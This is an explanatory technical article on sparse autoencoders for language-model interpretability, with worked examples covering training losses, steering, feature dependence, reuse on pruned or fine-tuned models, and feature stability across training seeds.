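# Fixed sparse autoencoder concepts and the evaluation of their interpretability in language models

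## What a sparse autoencoder learns from a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of another neural network, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state of the language model as a sum of a few directions from a long list, which it learns during training. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a model's internal workings produce its output. SAEs are appealing because the directions in the list are often easier to understand than the raw numbers inside the model.

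### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token separately. Both parts add their output to a running total called the residual stream, so the activation after a given layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers can train an SAE on the residual stream or on the output of one part of a layer.

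Each number in an MLP activation is the output of one neuron. These numbers are hard to interpret individually because few neurons in language models are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one coherent concept, such as the word "blue". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Single numbers are an even less natural unit in the residual stream, because no operation there treats one axis differently from any other direction.

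### The superposition hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed the explanation that led to SAEs in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one property makes others look weakly present too, an effect called interference. If the properties are rare, most of this interference never happens, since properties with overlapping directions seldom occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, adds that frequent properties may need directions that overlap less with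 others for the same reason. A neuron in such a network contributes to many of these directions, so it responds to many unrelated properties.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five properties of synthetic data, some more important than others, into two dimensions. With dense data, the network kept the two most important properties at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

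The evidence for superposition is less direct in large language models, where Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis. One reason is that neurons can become polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with an example. Suppose a model has a single on-or-off neuron, and the text has four equally common properties, A to D, which never occur together and which each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

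SAEs also assume that each concept corresponds to a single direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, such as concepts that a model spreads over several interacting dimensions. An SAE's list of single directions represents such concepts poorly.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If each activation is a sum of a few directions out of many, it should be possible to recover those directions from a large sample of activations. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning. Finding the exact best combination of directions for every activation is far too slow, so an SAE replaces the search with a single fast step.

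Let x be an activation with n numbers, and let the SAE have m features, with m normally much larger than n. The encoder computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

and the decoder computes

x_hat = W_dec z + b_dec.

W_enc has one row of weights per feature. Multiplying a row by the activation x measures how strongly x points in that row's direction, b_enc shifts the result up or down, and the function f sets weak or negative results to zero. The output is the code z, a list of m feature strengths, most of them zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, adds up the results and adds a constant offset, b_dec, to produce the reconstruction x_hat. A feature consists of a row of encoder weights, the threshold the result has to pass, and a decoder direction.

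Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

L = ‖x − x_hat‖² + λ S(z).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, S(z), is a sparsity penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, an SAE with more features than dimensions could copy its input without separating anything. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations. The language model's weights stay fixed during training.

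The loss rewards only accuracy and sparsity, so a low loss does not establish that the dictionary matches any structure the language model uses. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited features keeps one direction for every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with a single active feature per token, but its dictionary would explain nothing.

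### A worked example

Take a language model whose activations have just two numbers, and an SAE with three features. The decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), each of length 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder rows equal the decoder directions, every encoder bias is −0.2, the decoder offset is zero, and f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The model reads the token "Lisbon" and computes the activation (2.0, 0.1). The encoder then gives:

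- Feature 1: 1 × 2.0 + 0 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.8
- Feature 2: 0 × 2.0 + 1 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, which becomes 0
- Feature 3: −0.6 × 2.0 − 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −1.48, which becomes 0

The code is (1.8, 0, 0), and the decoder turns it into 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0). The reconstruction misses the activation by (0.2, 0.1), so the squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. If the penalty is the sum of the strengths and λ is 0.1, the loss for this token is 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.23.

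Three more tokens go through the same SAE:

| Token | Activation | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | (2.0, 0.1) | (1.8, 0, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 0.05 |
| verb | (0.1, 1.5) | (0, 1.3, 0) | (0, 1.3) | 0.05 |
| seven | (−1.2, −1.6) | (0, 0, 1.8) | (−1.08, −1.44) | 0.04 |
| Danish | (1.1, 1.2) | (0.9, 1.0, 0) | (0.9, 1.0) | 0.08 |

Two numbers summarise the SAE's performance. L0 is the average number of features active on a token, here (1 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.25. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. The squared distances of the four activations from their average, (0.5, 0.3), add up to 11.56, and the squared reconstruction errors add up to 0.22, so explained variance is 1 − 0.22 / 11.56, or 98.1%. Some papers report the remaining share instead. Gao and colleagues divide the reconstruction error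 by the error of always predicting the average activation, which would give 1.9% here.

Neither number means much alone, because an SAE that uses more features per token will usually reconstruct better. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.75 between L0 and explained variance in its experiments with JumpReLU SAEs, a variant explained below.

Even a good reconstruction can lose information the language model uses. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from their largest SAE. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a less strict scale, which uses setting the activations to zero as its baseline.

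### How SAE variants enforce sparsity

The earliest SAEs for language models combined ReLU with an L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths used above. This penalty reduces the strengths of strong features as well as weak ones, so the SAE underestimates how strongly a feature is present. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains this problem and a loophole in the penalty. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at 1.

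TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each token. In the example, with the −0.2 biases removed and k set to 1, "Danish" loses one of its two features and explained variance falls to 89%.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of strengths across a whole batch of tokens. Keeping five strengths across the four tokens leaves two for "Danish" and one for each of the others, and explained variance rises to 99.8%. On real text, some tokens used a single feature and others more than 80. After training, one global threshold replaces the fixed number, so a token's code no longer depends on which other tokens are in the batch.

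JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature, set strengths below it to zero and leave strengths above it unchanged. They are penalized directly for the number of active features. With every threshold at 0.5, the example again reaches 99.8% at an L0 of 1.25, against 98.1% for ReLU at the same L0. The entire gain comes from no longer subtracting 0.2 from each strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at equal sparsity, and randomly chosen features from the two were about equally interpretable, both to people and in automated tests.

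Matryoshka SAEs order the features in the dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, require the first block of features to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first two blocks together, and so on, which pushes general features to the front and specific ones to the back. They wanted to counter two problems in large dictionaries: feature splitting, where a general concept breaks into narrow ones, and feature absorption, where a general feature fails to activate in cases that a narrower feature takes over. The ordering slightly reduces reconstruction accuracy. It works with the other sparsity rules, and they used BatchTopK for their tests on Gemma 2 2B.

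### History

In the 1990s, neuroscientists used sparse coding to break natural images into simple components, which turned out to resemble what cells in the visual cortex respond to. Two groups applied SAEs to language models in 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, small open models whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 numbers per token. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. In 2024, researchers moved to much larger models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Many features in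 large SAEs went dead, meaning that at some point in training they stopped responding to any token. In Anthropic's largest SAE, only 12 million of 34 million features were alive, while Gao and colleagues got the dead share down to 7%. Other teams then released SAEs for open models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. The equations for SAEs have hardly changed since, although GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet have had several generations of successors.

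### Features, concepts and names

Training an SAE uses no concept names. The SAE takes in activations and outputs activations, and the loss compares the two. In the worked example, feature 1 is active on "Lisbon" and "Danish", so someone looking at those tokens might name it "Europe" or "capital letters". The choice of name doesn't change the encoder weights or the decoder direction, and finding out which name fits better would require more text.

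Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish features from concepts in *Position*, which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. They define a feature as a numerical value and a concept as a quality, expressed in ordinary language, that an input may or may not have. A feature is interpretable when its values track the presence of a single concept. They contrast SAEs, whose features must be matched to concepts after training, with concept bottleneck models, networks whose designers choose the concepts before training. Barez and colleagues use "concept" more broadly, to include units of information that humans have no words for. Evaluations of interpretability mostly need the narrower definition, because a description must be written down before it can be tested.

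People can name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, but with thousands or millions of features, researchers mostly use a language model. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-4, which described one of the first five features in a Pythia dictionary as "legal terms and court case references". It described another as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns, so that feature does not seem to represent a single concept.

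A sparse autoencoder can also split one human concept across several features. The dictionary that Cunningham and colleagues studied has at least three features for the apostrophe. One is active only on apostrophes, though not on all of them, and removing it from the residual stream mainly lowered the model's predicted probability of an "s" next, as in "let's". Two others respond to apostrophes in different contexts, one in words like "I'll" and the other in words like "don't".

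## What is fixed after training, and why one concept cannot be changed alone

A trained SAE is fixed, meaning that its encoder weights and biases, thresholds, decoder directions, decoder offset and number of features no longer change. The code still varies from token to token, but the same activation always gives the same code. Training the SAE with another seed would have produced a partly different dictionary.

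*ClasSAE* (2026) points out that users have to search the frozen dictionary for features that match the concepts they care about, because training uses no concept names.

Users can still do three things with a finished SAE:

| Operation | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an explanation | The words attached to a feature | All weights, codes and outputs |
| Steering | The language model's activations while it runs | All SAE weights |
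| Dropping a feature | The size of the dictionary and the quality of the reconstruction | The weights of the remaining features |

Dropping a feature means deleting its row of encoder weights and its decoder direction. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues do this with SAEs for image models in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and point out that reconstruction gets worse because the deleted features carried information. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, the other features keep their strengths, since each strength depends only on that feature's own encoder weights and threshold. In a TopK SAE, deleting an active feature makes the next strongest feature active in its place.

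### Steering a feature without altering it

To steer a model, a user encodes an activation, changes one or more entries of the code, and lets the model continue from the altered activation. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) sets a feature's strength to a chosen value, a method called clamping. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of models that control robots, multiplies the strength by a factor. Multiplying has no effect on an inactive feature, whereas clamping can switch it on.

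The obvious way to apply the change is to decode the edited code and use the result as the new activation. But this also discards everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the damage can be large, as the experiment with GPT-4 in the previous section showed. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an edit that avoids the problem. Let h be the activation (x in the earlier equations), z its code, D the decoder matrix and b the decoder offset. The reconstruction error is e = h − (b + Dz). Replacing z with the edited code z' and adding the error back gives

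h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' − z).

The offset and the error cancel, so only the intended change remains. Editing a single feature adds its decoder direction, multiplied by the change in the feature's strength.

In the earlier worked example, the token "Lisbon" had the activation (2.0, 0.1), the code (1.8, 0, 0) and the reconstruction (1.8, 0). Doubling the strength of feature 1 to 3.6 with the error-preserving edit gives h' = (3.8, 0.1), while decoding the edited code directly would give (3.6, 0). Direct decoding would move the activation from (2.0, 0.1) to (1.8, 0) even with no edit, so a change in the model's output could come from the reconstruction error alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the error-preserving edit may still create an activation unlike anything the model produces on ordinary text.

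Steering changes the language model's behavior but not the concept. Steering a "Europe" feature may make the model write more about Europe, but the feature's encoder weights and decoder direction stay the same, so the effect ends when steering stops. Changing the concept would mean changing which activations make the feature active or which direction it adds.

### How features depend on one another

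A feature's meaning depends on both its encoder weights and its decoder direction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats a feature as this pair, although researchers often identify it with its decoder direction alone. Two features with the same decoder direction but different encoder weights would activate on different text, so they could need different explanations.

Training fits both parts of a feature together with those of all other features. The loss compares an activation with the sum of the active features' contributions, so the best direction for one feature depends on what the others contribute. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) measures how strongly two features interact in the reconstruction by multiplying the overlap of their decoder directions by the average product of their strengths. The result is zero if the directions are at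 right angles or if the features are never active together. Otherwise, changing one feature affects how strong the other should be.

A small example makes this concrete. Suppose an SAE has two features, with decoder directions d1 = (1, 0) and d2 = (0.6, 0.8), and no offset. The activation (2.6, 0.8) has the code (2, 1), because

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

Suppose we change d2 to (0, 1) so that feature 2 stands for another concept. With the old code, the reconstruction becomes (2, 1), which misses the activation by (0.6, −0.2), a squared error of 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. The only code that now reconstructs the activation exactly is (2.6, 0.8), so feature 1 needs a strength of 2.6 instead of 2, even though only d2 changed.

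The encoder weights explain this dependence. In the original dictionary, the row that gives feature 1 its correct strength is (1, −0.75), since 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2. The −0.75 term subtracts feature 2's contribution to the first number. Changing d2 to (0, 1) removes that contribution, so feature 1's existing encoder weights become wrong and its correct row is now (1, 0).

The SAE does not correct this by itself, because it does not search for the best code for each activation. The old encoder still gives feature 1 a strength of 2. Whoever made the edit can either leave the other features alone and accept a worse reconstruction, or resume training and let them change.

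A real SAE has more features than dimensions, which makes overlap unavoidable. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) uses SAEs with up to 262,144 features for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google whose activations have 1,152 numbers. With so many features, several codes may reconstruct an activation about equally well, whereas the example has a single correct code. But few features are active on any one token, and editing a feature mainly affects those that overlap with it and are active on the same token.

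Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, measured this kind of dependence in SAEs for language models. They trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, made a copy of each with 64 extra features, and trained both versions on the same further 250 million tokens. The decoder directions of the old features differed between the two versions along the directions of the new features, by more than chance would explain. If features were independent, adding new ones should have had no such systematic effect. The effect was much larger in small SAEs, especially those with 4,096 features or fewer, but it remained above zero in every SAE they tested on Gemma 2 2B, the largest of which had 65,536 features.

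Their explanation is that an SAE with too few features mixes correlated concepts. They demonstrated this with synthetic data built from two known directions, where the second occurred only with the first. An SAE with a single feature learned mostly the first direction, with about a quarter as much of the second mixed in, because this mixture gave a lower reconstruction error than the first direction alone. If a feature is added, it can take over the direction that was mixed into the old feature, and the old feature then loses it.

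In one of their cases, they added a single feature to an SAE with 8,192 features and resumed training. The new feature became active on references to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the largest component in the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to style sheets. This experiment added a concept rather than redefining one, and the average effect was small in wide dictionaries. Still, it suggests that editing a feature most affects the features closest to it in meaning.

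Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more extreme form of dependence. In many language models, a few very large values cause most of the variation in activations to lie along one direction. The SAEs they trained on ten models usually built this direction out of several dozen features, each pointing only partly along it. The parts that point elsewhere cancel when the features are active together, so removing one feature leaves the others' unwanted parts uncancelled. In four of the models, removing only the part of an important feature that lay outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage caused by removing the whole feature. Such features made up about 1% of those alive, but they ranked highest in importance in the most affected models.

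### Editing the weights directly

Anyone can change the numbers in an SAE, and some edits are harmless. Doubling a decoder direction and halving its feature's strengths, as in the loophole described earlier, changes neither the reconstructions nor the concept. Overwriting a dead feature amounts to adding a concept. It does not damage an existing one, because the dead feature was never active, but Chanin and colleagues' results suggest that the old features would shift if training resumed.

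Raising a feature's threshold comes closer to a real redefinition. In the earlier example, feature 1 had a strength of 1.8 on "Lisbon" and 0.9 on "Danish". With a threshold of 1, it would be active only on "Lisbon", so its concept would be narrower, and the strengths of the other features would not change. But nothing would replace its contribution on "Danish", where the squared error would rise from 0.08 to 1.25. Raising a threshold also excludes weaker cases before stronger ones, so no threshold could keep "Danish" and exclude "Lisbon".

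The remaining option is to overwrite the encoder weights and decoder direction of an active feature. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, the encoder would still compute the same strengths for all other features. But those strengths were right for the old feature and can give a wrong reconstruction with the new one, as the two-feature example shows. The edit would be safe only if neither the old nor the new direction overlapped with the directions of features active at the same time, which is unlikely in a large dictionary.

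The defensible claim is therefore that a standard SAE offers no operation that redefines one concept while the other features keep their weights and all the features together reconstruct activations as well as before. This is narrower than saying that the concepts cannot be changed. It does not rule out useful edits with small side effects, and it does not cover methods that extend the SAE or tie some of its features to labels.

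Concept bottleneck models, by contrast, define each concept separately through its labels. *Concept-SAE* (2025) describes these models as using supervised training to match internal values to predefined concepts, then requiring the prediction to pass through those values. A designer who wants "bird" to exclude penguins can relabel the penguin pictures and train again. An SAE has no labels to correct, so there is no separate definition of any one concept to edit.

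Choosing the concepts in advance also limits a concept bottleneck model, which cannot find concepts that its designers did not think of. An SAE can find such concepts, but it may miss ones that the designers want. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the image model CLIP, using ImageNet images, and matched each feature to the best-fitting entry in a list of concepts. In two lists drawn up for ImageNet, 27% and 45% of the concepts matched no feature. These figures may overstate how many concepts the SAE missed, since a feature that fits two similar concepts counts for only one of them.

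### Reusing a dictionary on a changed model

An SAE's weights can stay the same while the language model changes. Developers fine-tune models (train them further on particular tasks) and prune them (set some of their weights to zero to save memory and computation). Training new SAEs for every version takes a lot of computation, so researchers often reuse old ones. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of negation in several languages, applied SAEs trained on the base versions of Llama and Qwen models to the instruction-tuned versions, because no SAEs trained on the tuned versions were available. For Gemma 3, it could use SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model.

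*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tested released SAEs on pruned models. It compared magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, with Wanda, which also considers the typical size of each weight's inputs. The table gives the share of variance that the SAEs left unexplained, L0, and the language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

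| Model | Pruning | Unexplained variance | L0 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 0.283 | 93.1 | 489 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 50% | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 50% | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |

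Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep their existing SAEs, at least at moderate pruning levels. With half its weights pruned, Gemma 3 1B has perplexities that show it no longer works as a language model, yet the SAE leaves only 2.4% or 7.7% of the variance in its activations unexplained. Good reconstruction in this case is little evidence that the features still stand for the same concepts. The result for Gemma 2 2B with 30% Wanda pruning is more useful, because both the language model's performance and the SAE's reconstruction changed little.

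Low unexplained variance can also mislead when one direction contains most of the variance, because an SAE can score well by reconstructing that direction and little else. Delisle and Tan identified this problem. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The gap was smaller in Gemma Scope 2, the released SAEs for Gemma 3, where the unexplained share was typically about twice as large outside the dominant direction as overall.

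A better test compares the old SAE with a new one trained on the changed model. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) reports this comparison for Gemma 2 2B after 50% Wanda pruning. In the residual stream, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%. The gap was wider for the MLP output, where the original explained 63.1% and the new one 75.0%. The original SAE left 13.3% of the residual-stream variance unexplained, but Borobia and colleagues report 37.3% for the same model, layer and kind of pruning, so such figures are comparable only within a study.

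Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, made the same kind of comparison for instruction tuning, using Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens over several steps rather than writing strictly from left to right. They trained one SAE on the base model and one on the instruction-tuned model at each of six layers, then inserted both into the instruction-tuned model. From layer 1 to layer 23, the two SAEs reconstructed activations about equally well and had nearly the same effect on the model's predictions. At layer 27, the deepest, the base model's SAE harmed predictions much more, especially when the model was answering instructions. Because Wang and colleagues measured the effect on predictions as well as explained variance, their results are stronger evidence for reuse than the pruning figures, although they come from one model of an unusual type.

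Even where reconstruction remains accurate, the features may be active on different tokens. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, applied the same frozen SAEs before and after, and compared the results using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. After the model had trained on 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity between its original and new activations at layer 22 was 0.960, but the similarity between the SAE codes was only 0.557. At layer 7, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

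Chopra takes the drop as evidence of a real change inside the model. This is reasonable because the SAE was the same both times, but it is less clear how much the concepts changed. A small shift in an activation can push a feature across its threshold and change the code a lot. The raw activations may also look more similar than they are, because a few dominant dimensions can largely determine the measured similarity.

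Under either possibility, a feature that is still active may or may not stand for the same concept. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, assume that it usually does. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical problems and found that 100 features accounted for 25% of the total change in the codes. Setting the most changed features to zero quickly reduced the model's mathematical accuracy, while removing random features did not. This supports a link between those features and mathematical ability, but a feature could keep that link and still respond to different steps or symbols than before. Chopra names the affected features with explanations written for the original model, so those names depend on the same assumption. Checking that assumption would require testing the old explanations on text that the changed model processes.

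## How seed, size and data decide which concepts are fixed

The fixed dictionary of a trained SAE could be the language model's own list of concepts, or it could be one of many equally good lists. In the first case, retraining the SAE with a different seed, number of features or text should produce much the same dictionary, and researchers have tried all three changes.

### Comparing two seeds

Features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 3,407 in another. Researchers therefore match features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and usually treat two features as the same if the similarity is at least 0.7. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never have a similarity this high. But matched directions can still be up to about 46 degrees apart, so matched features need not be identical. A feature is stable across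 seeds if it reliably has a match in SAEs that differ only in their seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict version of this test. An algorithm paired each feature in one SAE with exactly one feature in the other to maximize average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both runs chose the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. On the larger Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,072 features shared only 30%.

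The share of unmatched features fell slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well it predicted where the feature is active. The algorithm paired this feature with one that had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. Someone who trains a single SAE will therefore miss interpretable features that another seed would have found.

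Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss, which has many local optima, meaning solutions that no small change can improve. The seed determines which of them training reaches. The overlap fell when the SAE had more features or more of them active at once, and it rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

### What stable and unstable features contribute

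A single overlap figure doesn't show whether the features that change from seed to seed matter. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured stability feature by feature. The study trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and recorded how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs) and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

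Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from the code did far more harm than removing four times as many unstable ones. The factor of four more than makes up for unstable features being active less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable ones. Removing the unstable features barely changed explained variance and only slightly worsened GPT-2's predictions. The two groups also tended to represent different things. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable features but only 11% of those of stable features. Explanations of stable features more often described phrases, grammatical roles or broader topics.

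The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed activations worst. JumpReLU reached the same explained variance as TopK with about a third as many unstable features, although it needed a somewhat higher L0. Seed dependence therefore depends partly on the training method. Even after 10 billion training tokens, about 8% of features in the TopK SAEs were still unstable.

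The decoder directions of unstable features occupy a smaller part of the activation space than those of stable features, and that part is largely the same for every seed, so unstable features are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that autoencoders trained with different seeds often learn the same subspace but divide it into features differently.

A three-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. The directions in each set are at right angles to each other, and both SAEs can reconstruct the activation (3, 6, 3) exactly. The first uses the code (3, 6, 3) and the second uses (5, 5, 2), so each uses three features. Yet the highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so by the usual rule the two SAEs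 share no features.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in synthetic data, but they note that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model. They also built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often across their runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary can therefore be more stable without reconstructing much worse, but this method requires training several SAEs first.

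Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a way to identify stable features that takes less computation. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each of three values of k, the number of features active on each token. The share of features with a match in the SAEs from both other seeds was 64.2% with k = 64, 55.7% with k = 128 and only 3.4% with k = 256. Most features were dead with k = 256, but only about 16% of the live ones were stable either. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so 256 active features is hardly a sparse description, and many different dictionaries may reconstruct such activations about equally well.

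Lim and colleagues found that features were more likely to recur across seeds if their ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary pointed in similar directions. They had expected isolated directions to be the most stable, because every seed would have to find them. Given one stable and one unstable feature, this measure of crowding ranks the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 61% for how often the feature is active. Combining six such measurements from a single training run raises the figure to 87%. The matches also appear to be genuine, since matched features were mostly active on the same tokens. This check covered only matched features, so it does not show whether Gerasimov and colleagues are right about unmatched ones.

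The percentages from these three studies are not directly comparable because each used a different rule for what counts as stable. All three also trained every seed on the same text in the same order. Lim and colleagues say this probably makes features easier to match. SAEs trained fully independently may agree less.

### Identifiability

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data determines its parameters. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, adapt the idea to SAEs. Take two SAEs trained independently on data from the same source. Let f and f′ be their encoders, and let D and D′ be their decoder matrices. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, in the limit of infinite data, there is a matrix Π that only reorders features and flips signs, such that

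‖f(x) − Π f′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every activation x, and

‖D − D′ Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D.

The definition requires both the codes and the dictionaries to agree, within the error bounds ε_z and ε_D, once the features are in the same order. It is informative only when both bounds are small.

The studies above compared dictionaries, but SAEs with matching dictionaries do not necessarily activate the same features. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct activations equally well while making different features active on the same input. They also trained TopK SAEs with 40 active features per token on Pythia-160M. After matching, the decoder directions had an average similarity of 0.81, but the overlap between the sets of active features was only 0.40, or about 23 of the 40 features. Allowing negative feature strengths raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 of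 40, but made reconstruction slightly worse. This matters for explanations because they predict when a feature is active, and two features with similar directions may be active on different text.

Identifiability is necessary for the claim that an SAE finds the model's own concepts, since two different lists cannot both be correct. But it isn't sufficient, because a training method can produce the same errors with every seed.

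### Splitting and absorption

SAEs with more features tend to divide concepts more finely, an effect called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE with about 16,000 features had separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and capital "L", instead of one for both. The SAE came from Gemma Scope, Google's released SAEs for Gemma 2. They don't regard such splits as a serious problem, because both features are easy to recognize and some tasks may need the finer distinction.

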